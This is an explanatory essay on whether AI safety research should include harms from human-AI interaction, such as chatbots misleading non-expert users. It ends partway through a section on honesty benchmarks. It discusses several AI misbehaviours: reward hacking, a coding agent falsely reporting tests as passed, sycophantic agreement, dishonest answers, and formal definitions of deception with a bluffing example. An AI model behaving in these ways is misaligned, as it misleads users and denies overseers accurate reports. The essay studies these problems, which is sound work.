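# Whether AI safety research should include harms from human-AI interaction, such as misleading users

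## The question and the background it needs

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It clearly covers some cases, such as a self-driving car that fails to brake, but others are disputed. Suppose a chatbot gives a parent a wrong but convincing answer about a child's fever. The harm comes from the parent believing the answer and staying at home, even though the software has not crashed and no attacker has tampered with it. Researchers disagree on whether preventing that harm is safety research, ordinary product improvement, or part of a neighbouring field such as human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers.

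The disagreement has practical consequences when funders decide which research to support. Suppose a researcher applies for a grant to find out whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, misleads people who have no medical or programming training. She defines misleading a user as causing them to hold a false belief, whether or not anyone built the system to do that. She wants to recruit volunteers, have them question the model, and count how many come away believing something false. The funder supports research on "safe learning-enabled systems", so it must decide whether her project is safety research.

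Interaction harm is harm that arises through a person's use of an AI system and that nobody can see in the system's output alone. For example, if the system gives a wrong dose, a pharmacist will probably discard it, but a patient may take the pills.

### Learning-enabled systems

Machine learning produces software by fitting it to data, whereas a conventional programmer writes out the rules. A learning-enabled system is any system with at least one component made by machine learning. Engineers use the term for machines that have to be dependable. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) applies it to an autonomous aviation system and shows how to calculate the probability that the whole system has the properties its designers want.

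Funders have used the term more broadly. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, defines it to include systems used in medicine, criminal justice and finance, as well as general-purpose learned systems that other people later apply in many fields. Large language models fit that last description. They are also increasingly used as components of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

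A chatbot is therefore a learning-enabled system, so the applicant easily meets that requirement. The word "safe" is harder to apply. An engineer can write down a safety condition for a small drone, such as "it never hits the ceiling", and test for it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls safety "less well-defined" for people who talk to chatbots.

### How developers train a language model

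In the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict which token comes next at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage. Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

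A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

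Developers call the further training post-training. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used RLHF in a three-step process to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They did this because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

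1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. It turns any answer into a single number.
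3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. No person rated anything at this stage.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training also improved accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

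The method rewards approval, though. Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses is often just better than the alternatives, not correct in any absolute sense. If a rater sees two wrong explanations of a drug interaction and picks the clearer one, the reward model learns from that choice as it would from any other. A rater who knows pharmacology might flag both explanations, but one who doesn't has to judge them mostly by how they read.

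RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use AI systems to do some of the rating, and since late 2024 they have relied more and more on what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. This works when the answer can be checked, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution. It is harder to see how a program would check an answer to "should I worry about this rash?"

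### Why an answer can be fluent and wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different, believable title, and none was right. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

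Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur throughout the training text. If a person's birthday appears in that text only once in passing, or never, the model can't infer it from other birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern. But the model has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it writes a grammatical sentence with the wrong date.

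Kalai and colleagues make this exact by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements, and sorting valid statements from false ones. They imagine a test set, half of it valid statements and half of it randomly chosen errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the two. They then prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right date, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, covers the statements to which the model gives a probability above a set threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total share of the training distribution. The researchers argue that pretraining tends to make δ small. With both terms small, the bound is about twice the sorting error. Where the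 facts are arbitrary, sorting is close to a coin toss, with an error rate near 50%, so the model errs nearly every time. A related rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The proof assumes error-free training text, so training on real text, which contains mistakes and half-truths, should be expected to produce more errors. The proof doesn't show that every model must make errors, since a model that always output "I don't know" would make none, though it would be a very poor model of language.

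Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. If developers tune their models to such tests, the highest-scoring models will be ones that guess.

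*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and the view that RLHF adds to the problem because raters favour answers that agree with them. It also cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions are right. So a model may hold some usable information about its own uncertainty that never appears in its output. Readers can judge only by the prose, which reads well whether or not the model is uncertain.

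### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert user is someone who cannot judge unaided whether the system's answer in a given field is right. Kalai could see at a glance that all three birthdays were wrong, but nearly everyone else is a non-expert on that subject.

The more important cases work the same way. A surgeon might ask a chatbot for a short program to compare infection rates on her ward before and after a change of procedure. The program runs and prints a tidy table, but it drops every patient whose follow-up date is missing, without warning. She knows far more about infections than the model's developers and might notice absurd rates, but she cannot read the code to see that patients were dropped. A programmer would quickly spot the error, but if he had a new pain in his chest, he might be unable to tell whether the chatbot's advice to wait until Monday was sound.

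Knowing how AI works doesn't help much with spotting its mistakes, which is a separate skill. Federal News Network, reporting on an interview with Michael Littman, then a division director at NSF, noted that most users probably lack the technical expertise to work out how a system reached its conclusions, and that even the most technically proficient people struggle to do so. But a nurse who has never heard of a neural network can still catch a wrong dose that an engineer who trains such networks for a living may miss.

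The word "unaided" matters too, because the surgeon could check her program with a textbook, a colleague or an afternoon of testing. Many people turn to a chatbot to avoid that effort, or because they have no colleague to ask. Researchers can't recruit from a general pool of non-experts and have to match the questions to the people, because a volunteer who is a non-expert on a study's medical questions may be an expert on its programming questions.

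### Who decides, and what changes

Three groups settle in practice whether a project like hers counts as safety research: funders, reviewers and researchers themselves.

Funders influence whether studies of misled users get done, because these studies have expenses that purely computational ones don't. They must pay participants, as well as specialists to establish the right answers. A single grant in the NSF program could provide $1.5 million over four years, which would cover much of this, but an applicant whose topic falls outside the program gets nothing from it, however good her design. The wording of a funder's call also affects what researchers propose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after requests for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic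 content. Research on patients and chatbots would not fit easily under any of those headings.

Reviewers advise funders and decide what gets published. At NSF, a program officer usually consults three to ten outside experts, weighs their advice and recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal. Those experts apply the standards of their own fields, so a control engineer may look for a mathematical guarantee where a psychologist would look for a well-run experiment with enough participants. Conferences and journals rely on similar experts, so a paper that one venue rejects as off-topic may have to appear in another, where fewer language model developers are likely to read it.

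Researchers influence which tests a model must pass by choosing what to measure. Developers compete on benchmarks, so they pay less attention to failures that no prominent benchmark measures. This is hard to change. Hallucination tests, for example, "have struggled to gain traction" among AI researchers, according to the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field quoted by Kalai and colleagues. Regulators and standards bodies also set tests, and the US Food and Drug Administration already certifies medical products based on clinical trials. If the field came to treat misleading a user as a safety failure, a developer might have to show before release that untrained people reach correct conclusions with the model's help, not just that the model scores well on a medical exam.

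The funder considering the proposal therefore faces two questions. The first is whether safety research should include harms of this sort, which depends on the field's purpose and on what it would gain or lose by including them.

The other question is how researchers can tell that a model misled anyone. They have to establish the right answer independently, find out what each volunteer believed before and after the conversation, and show that the model's answer caused any change in belief. They can't simply ask the model, or rely on the volunteers, because people who hold a false belief think it is true. A competent programmer can establish the right answer in minutes for a program that drops patients from a table, but two cardiologists may disagree about the chest pain.

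## What AI safety is taken to cover

Researchers define AI safety in several ways, and whether the applicant's project counts as safety research depends on which definition the funder uses. Researchers disagree about whether safety covers harms that depend on what a person believes or does.

### Preventing accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set an early technical agenda for the field. They focused on accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poorly designed AI systems in real use. In their account, an accident happens when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They noted that public discussions often called reducing this risk "AI safety".

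"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design, using an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may have chosen the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Second, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. The robot might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory, which is an example of distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in.

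An AI system can cause an accident without any component breaking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" to describe unintended harm, and says that a system can carry out its task effectively while causing something its designers wanted to avoid. If a chatbot misleads users because it has learned to please its raters, the harm could therefore count as accidental.

However, six years before ChatGPT, Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only output a recommendation to a person, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes, whose harms people can't necessarily correct. They seem to have assumed that the person receiving a recommendation can catch a bad one, but the non-expert users the applicant wants to study often can't.

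### Preventing catastrophe

Other writers use "AI safety" much more narrowly. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the field focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Safety community" as a convenient label for people concerned with existential threats and "AI-Ethics community" for those concerned with immediate effects, but acknowledges that the two groups' concerns overlap.

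*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a superintelligent system could destroy humanity. It treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, as the paper that turned this worry into a technical agenda. Amodei and colleagues, however, thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

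Definitions of catastrophe also differ in how much harm they require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One definition it quotes requires "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", while others are looser. Some definitions exclude lesser harms to keep the analysis on specific hazards. A single wrong drug dose would fall far below the quoted threshold, but a popular chatbot could recommend the same wrong dose to many people, and the wording doesn't make clear whether thousands of separate deaths would count.

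The catastrophe definition poorly describes what safety researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers and classed only 28 (1.3%) as research on catastrophic risk. That may understate how many researchers care about it, because 37% of the papers named no harm, and some of their authors may have had catastrophe in mind. Catastrophic risk still distinguishes safety research from AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers in the two fields and found words for catastrophic risk only in the safety papers.

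### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors defined safety long before chatbots existed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts their definition from an international standard. In this definition, harm typically means physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment, and risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate in the setting where it is used.

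Under this definition, nothing is perfectly safe, and the tolerable level of risk varies. It may differ between commercial and military use of the same aircraft. Engineers can meet very strict limits. At the 2022 rate for commercial jets, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. By contrast, an image classifier with a 5% error rate is considered excellent on a standard machine learning benchmark.

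In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for defining the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Following Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, he argues that safety belongs to the whole system, including the model, the interface, the people who use it and the rules they work under, so nobody can establish that a system is safe by examining the model alone.

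Dobbe therefore separates safety from reliability. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise argues that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification.

An example in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) shows how including the user changes the analysis of an accident. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the Tesla driver and the lorry driver had both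 made errors, but it also found that the car's design let its driver rely too heavily on the automation and that the system could not identify a crossing lorry. Leveson's principle is that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so reducing it means changing that environment.

Dobbe applies similar reasoning to general-purpose AI. He thinks it is often unrealistic to expect lay users to spot a malfunction. Once developers know how such malfunctions arise in use, they can foresee them, and whoever builds or deploys the system is responsible for preventing them.

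The engineering view therefore covers harm to users but defines harm fairly narrowly. On this view, a patient who believes the wrong dose is correct hasn't been harmed until taking it injures them. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) proposes adding psychological harm, partly because experience with social media has already led regulators to treat it as something a product can cause. The paper would leave out systemic harms, such as AI systems reinforcing existing injustices, because these pose practical problems that current safety methods can't solve. A safety engineer can estimate how often a product distresses its users and how badly, but would struggle to do the same for a gradual change across a whole society.

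Their proposal would only partly help the applicant. It would cover a volunteer who became severely anxious because of a false diagnosis, but not one who calmly believed something false about a drug and never acted on it, since that volunteer would have suffered no physical or obvious psychological harm.

### Preventing any harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This covers bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as terrorism and rogue AI. One list of harms they draw on includes misleading information and users relying too much on models.

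The definition classifies research projects by their aim, whereas Amodei and colleagues classify failures and the National Academies classify systems. The applicant's study would qualify even if she doesn't succeed, because she wants to reduce a harm. Some research on AI and society would not qualify, such as work on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible, because it aims to create a benefit rather than reduce a harm.

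Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked. But they distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides what they do, and the same researchers often treat misinformation or bias as marginal to their field. The two philosophers therefore present the definition as a proposal for how researchers ought to understand their field, not as a report of current practice.

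They also object to treating AI safety as a branch of engineering, because that would exclude useful work that relies on other methods. The objection has less force against Dobbe, because the system safety tradition he draws on explicitly includes cognitive psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. An experiment with volunteers would fit within that tradition.

### The National Science Foundation workshop

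NSF encountered this variety of definitions in its own grant program, which had begun with autonomous machines. Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a one-day workshop there on 26 February 2025 because it was difficult to say what safety means for chatbots and for clinicians receiving treatment recommendations. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) is the workshop's report.

About 80 people took part. Apart from several NSF staff, nearly all came from universities, and the participant list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Most of the program's grant-holders had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods (mathematical proofs about how programs behave) or cyber-physical systems (machines run by computers). The organisers also invited many researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing to add other perspectives. The report lists human-AI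 interaction researchers among the four communities whose ideas the field needs, but does not mention them in its account of these extra invitations.

After talks on uncertainty, on data and society, and on verification, the participants split into four groups to discuss how to define safety, design for it, analyse it and defend systems against attack. The group on definitions found no single meaning and sorted the candidates into three kinds:

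- Safety with respect to system states means that the system stays out of bad conditions. The condition can be precise, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit, or as vague as "bad things do not happen". Some participants preferred to measure a record, such as miles driven without an accident.
- Safety with respect to adversaries means that the system withstands people who try to make it misbehave, for instance by tampering with its inputs.
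- Safety with respect to people concerns the individuals and communities who interact with the system. A system might pass the other tests and still seem unsafe to them. On this view a safe system can explain its expected behaviour, its reasoning and its limitations, and a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe.

The applicant's project is closest to safety with respect to people, though not a perfect fit. That idea partly concerns whether people perceive a system as safe, and someone a chatbot has misled will often think it is safe. The requirement that a system communicate its limitations is more useful to the applicant, because a chatbot that states a wrong dose without expressing doubt has not met it.

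The participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. Scale also matters, because a fault in the software that runs a whole fleet of cars is worse than one bad driver. A widely used chatbot is like the fleet because the same model answers everyone.

The group on design discussed users directly. It thought designers should assume that people will make errors or use a system in unintended ways, and should ensure that the system causes no harm even then. Its examples included language models and medical devices as well as robots. But the group left open how to define and measure safety in interactions that involve trust, which is most of what the applicant would need to know. The workshop therefore supports calling her work safety research but doesn't provide a method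 for it.

### Where to look for harm

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), focuses more on where evaluators should look for harms than on which harms count. It proposes three layers of evaluation and illustrates them with misinformation.

At the capability layer, evaluators test the system and its components, for example by counting how often it produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system, because capability tests don't show whether anyone believes those statements. That depends on the user, the setting, and features such as whether the application labels its content as synthetic. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, such as a loss of trust in shared media, which depend on things like whether reliable fact-checkers exist.

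Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues place overreliance at the human interaction layer and recommend controlled experiments to study it. Their description of misinformation harms also mentions information that "causes people to develop false beliefs", which is very close to what the applicant means by misleading.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (Weidinger et al., 2023) surveyed the safety evaluations its authors knew of that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023. Most of these tested capabilities and revealed very little about what users came to believe. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare.

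### Five cases

The table compares the definitions by showing whether, under each one, research aimed at preventing a particular failure would be safety research. It includes the output-based definition that Dobbe criticises because that definition is also in use. The "whole system" column combines the National Academies' idea of harm with Dobbe's view that the user is part of the system.

| Case | Accidents | Catastrophes only | Harmful outputs | Whole system | Any harm |
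|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autopilot fails in unfamiliar weather | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot states a wrong drug dose with confidence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot answers correctly and the user misreads it | Depends on the designer's aim | No | No | Yes, if health or property is at risk | Yes |
| A coding agent reports tests as passed that it never ran | Yes, if harm follows | Only as an early warning | Depends on the software | Depends on the software | Yes |
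| A chatbot praises a user's mistaken plan | Yes, if harm follows | No | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Yes |

The autopilot case is easy to classify as a safety problem. The training data included no freezing fog, so the case is a plain example of distributional shift, and the National Academies warn that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs its training data didn't cover. Only the catastrophe definition excludes the case, because one crash is too small to count as a catastrophe.

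The wrong-dose case gets the same verdicts, but calling it an accident is less straightforward. Amodei and colleagues describe an accident's results as unexpected, but developers know that their models sometimes state falsehoods. Dobbe objects to calling harms "unintended" when the developer could have foreseen them. I have marked the case as an accident because no developer wants a model to give the wrong dose, although a developer who released the model knowing the risk would have a weak excuse.

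The definitions diverge most when a user misreads a correct answer. Suppose the chatbot correctly writes that an adult may take one tablet up to four times a day, and the user takes four tablets at once. The answer would pass a test at the capability layer, and nothing went wrong under the output-based definition. It is an accident if the designer wanted the user to take the right dose, but not if the designer wanted only a correct answer. An engineer who followed Leveson would ask how to reword the answer so that fewer people misread it.

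The harm from the coding agent's untested program depends on where it is used, which could be in a radiotherapy machine or on a recipe website. Reward hacking is one possible cause of the agent's false report, if its training rewarded reports of success. Someone who cares only about catastrophe might find this case more interesting than the wrong-dose case, even when the program is trivial, because a much more capable agent that misreported its work could conceal something far worse. This reasoning holds only if what researchers learn from today's agents also applies to later ones.

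How the definitions apply to the praised plan also depends on its content. If the user plans to stop taking blood pressure tablets, the engineering definition covers the case because the plan endangers their health. If the user plans to put all their savings into a badly located café, the harm is financial, and it is doubtful whether lost savings count as damage to property. Fearnley and colleagues' extension could cover the resulting distress. The any-harm definition covers both cases.

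### Disagreements about words and about effort

Some of these disagreements are only about words. One way to check is to imagine both sides using the same term and see whether they still disagree. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a letter written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, lists potentially unsafe medical diagnoses among the harmful applications its author wants to eliminate, but calls preventing them "responsible AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call it safety, but both sides agree that someone should prevent unsafe diagnoses.

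A shared definition of safety wouldn't settle the dispute over catastrophe. Even if the people most concerned about catastrophe agreed to call the wrong dose a safety problem, many would still want the money spent on the coding agent, or on systems that don't exist yet. They disagree with the applicant about how likely the worst outcomes are, how bad they would be, and whether studying today's users would help prevent them. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, found that researchers who disagree about priorities and solutions still want many of the same outcomes. Such agreement makes joint projects possible, but it doesn't help a funder with one grant left decide which project to choose.

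The definitions also differ in what they make a developer responsible for when a user misreads a correct answer. A developer who accepts the output-based definition can stop once the answer is correct, while one who accepts Dobbe's must also pay for studies of how people read the answers, and perhaps redesign the product. People could agree on what to call this work and would still disagree about who should do it.

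Even a purely verbal choice can have practical effects once institutions rely on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as an expert. For example, *Whose Safety?* reports that researchers mostly class documented harms to Black communities, in areas such as health and hiring, as bias and publish the work as ethics, and that none of the 2,182 safety papers names those communities.

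## What counts as misleading a user

The applicant defines misleading only by its result, a volunteer's false belief. Other researchers start from what the model did or "knew", and they use "misleading" for several faults that need different tests.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a mole on his arm is harmless, and he later learns that it is a melanoma. The chatbot may simply have made a factual error. If it said "certainly harmless", and its answers at that level of confidence are right only 60% of the time, it was also poorly calibrated. It was dishonest if it internally estimated that the mole was dangerous, and deceptive if it gave the false answer to influence what he believed or did. If it agreed that the mole was harmless because he had said so himself, it was sycophantic. It could also have misled him through selective truth, by telling him accurately that most moles are harmless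 but leaving out that his had two warning signs. Overreliance is a fault in how the man uses the chatbot, in which he accepts its answers more often than their accuracy justifies.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that people often confuse, and add a third that connects them:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
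- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest system states only what it believes, so it is truthful if all its beliefs are true. If it has false beliefs, it will still state falsehoods. These standards are ideals, and in practice the researchers call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) favors holding AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because truthfulness is easier to check. An inspector can compare a statement about a drug with the evidence on the drug without working out what the model believes. The paper also raises the concern that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for making some false claim, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the claim.

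Because no system can avoid every falsehood, "Truthful AI" (2021) proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to recognise this. For example, a chatbot that misstates a dose printed in standard reference books has been negligent, but one that repeats a dose that a trial discredited that morning probably hasn't.

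This standard deliberately does not cover selective truth. Evans and colleagues would like systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes being well calibrated and not using true statements to mislead, but they think this is too vague to enforce. They suggest that users ask a truthful system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would call its last answer misleading. That might work well for a suspicious user, but the man with the mole had no reason to ask.

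They also considered a standard against harmful falsehoods, but rejected it because inspectors would have to trace a statement's effects long afterwards and would miss people who never realised a system had deceived them. The applicant's experiment avoids much of this difficulty because she knows who talked to the model and can test their beliefs straight after the conversation, although she still won't see what they do a month later.

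### What it means to say that a model believes something

Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes, and it isn't obvious that a language model has beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a practical approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Programmers often do this. When a coding assistant keeps producing commands for the wrong package manager, a programmer says it "thinks" she uses that package manager, corrects it, and gets better commands.

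The method works best when we know what the agent wants. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. But researchers disagree about what goals a language model has, if any, so they often have to guess at its goals and beliefs together. Its apparent beliefs also change with the wording of the prompt more than a person's or an animal's would. And a chatbot in conversation only produces text. When a pharmacist calls a drug safe but keeps it from her own child, her action shows that she doesn't believe what she said. A chatbot that contradicts itself gives us only two conflicting statements, and it is hard to tell which one reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues think agents that take actions, such as coding agents, may provide better evidence.

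With those cautions, the table uses "internal estimate" for the belief that best predicts the model's answers when nobody is pressing it towards one.

| Case | Is the statement true? | Does the model's internal estimate agree with it? | Does the user end with a true belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error: a chatbot gives the wrong daily limit for a painkiller because it learned the wrong figure | No | Yes | No |
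| Dishonesty: a coding agent reports that every test passed, but its internal estimate is that two failed | No | No | No |
| Sycophancy: a user says antibiotics will cure her cold and the chatbot agrees, though it gives the right answer to people who state no view | No | Probably not | No |
| Selective truth: a user asks if St John's wort is safe; the chatbot says that shops sell it without a prescription and omits that it can make her contraceptive pill less effective | Yes | Yes | No |
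| Misreading: a chatbot writes "one tablet up to four times a day" and the user understands four tablets at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poor calibration: a chatbot says a rash is "definitely" eczema on an internal estimate of 60%, and it is eczema | Yes, about the rash | Only in part | Yes about the rash, no about how certain it is |
| Accidental truth: a chatbot gives in to a programmer who insists that a function still exists, against its internal estimate, and the programmer is right | Yes | No | Yes |
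| Harmless error: a chatbot tells an experienced Python programmer that lists start at position 1, and she knows they start at 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column gives the applicant's outcome, and neither of the other columns reliably predicts it. True statements leave two of the users with a false belief. The Python programmer is told something false, but it doesn't affect her because she is an expert. A beginner might spend an evening on the same error. A false belief can also be harmless. Someone who learns the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin has been misled but is unlikely to be harmed.

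The harm done by a model's false statements depends partly on how much users trust the model. Evans and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3's many falsehoods did little damage, partly because it was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but users have more reason to believe the errors that remain.

The rows for selective truth and misreading have identical answers, although a fuller response would have prevented the first and a clearer one the second. The rows for dishonesty and sycophancy nearly match, and to tell them apart a researcher has to ask why the model produced the statement.

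### Deception

Definitions of deception usually include a purpose. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title draws on research into animal signals and describes systems that cause false beliefs to benefit themselves.

Francis Rhys Ward and others have given a formal definition, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

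1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention can both be tested through behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the agent would be content to switch policies were the outcome guaranteed anyway.

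Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses whether to defend or retreat. An attacker sees that choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreating. If a weak defender retreats, the attacker attacks and the defender earns 1 point. If a weak defender defends, the attacker takes it for strong and doesn't attack, so the defender earns 2 points. The attacker is right to hold back, because nine out of ten defenders are strong.

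The weak defender's bluff meets all three conditions. The defender intends to prevent the attack, since it would retreat if it knew that no attack was coming. The attacker acts on the false belief that the defender is strong, and the defender doesn't share that belief.

The third condition is weaker than it may look, because S only has to lack the belief. A chatbot that has no idea when someone's birthday is and invents a date would satisfy it. Whether the chatbot also satisfies the first condition depends on why it gave the date. If training had taught it to give a date because people rate confident answers highly, and it would have admitted ignorance if a high rating had been guaranteed anyway, then the definition might well count this as deception, even without anything like a conscious plan.

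Smith and colleagues want a narrower notion of deception. They adapt a scale from research on animals, in which a stick insect deceives passively, through its appearance. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs to go out. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. One way to tell the last two apart is to see what happens when the target becomes sceptical. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues call only the player's kind of deception "strategic", and they doubt that researchers yet have clear examples of it in language models that they could use to test a detector.

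### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Developers have often reported tests of factual accuracy as if they measured honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

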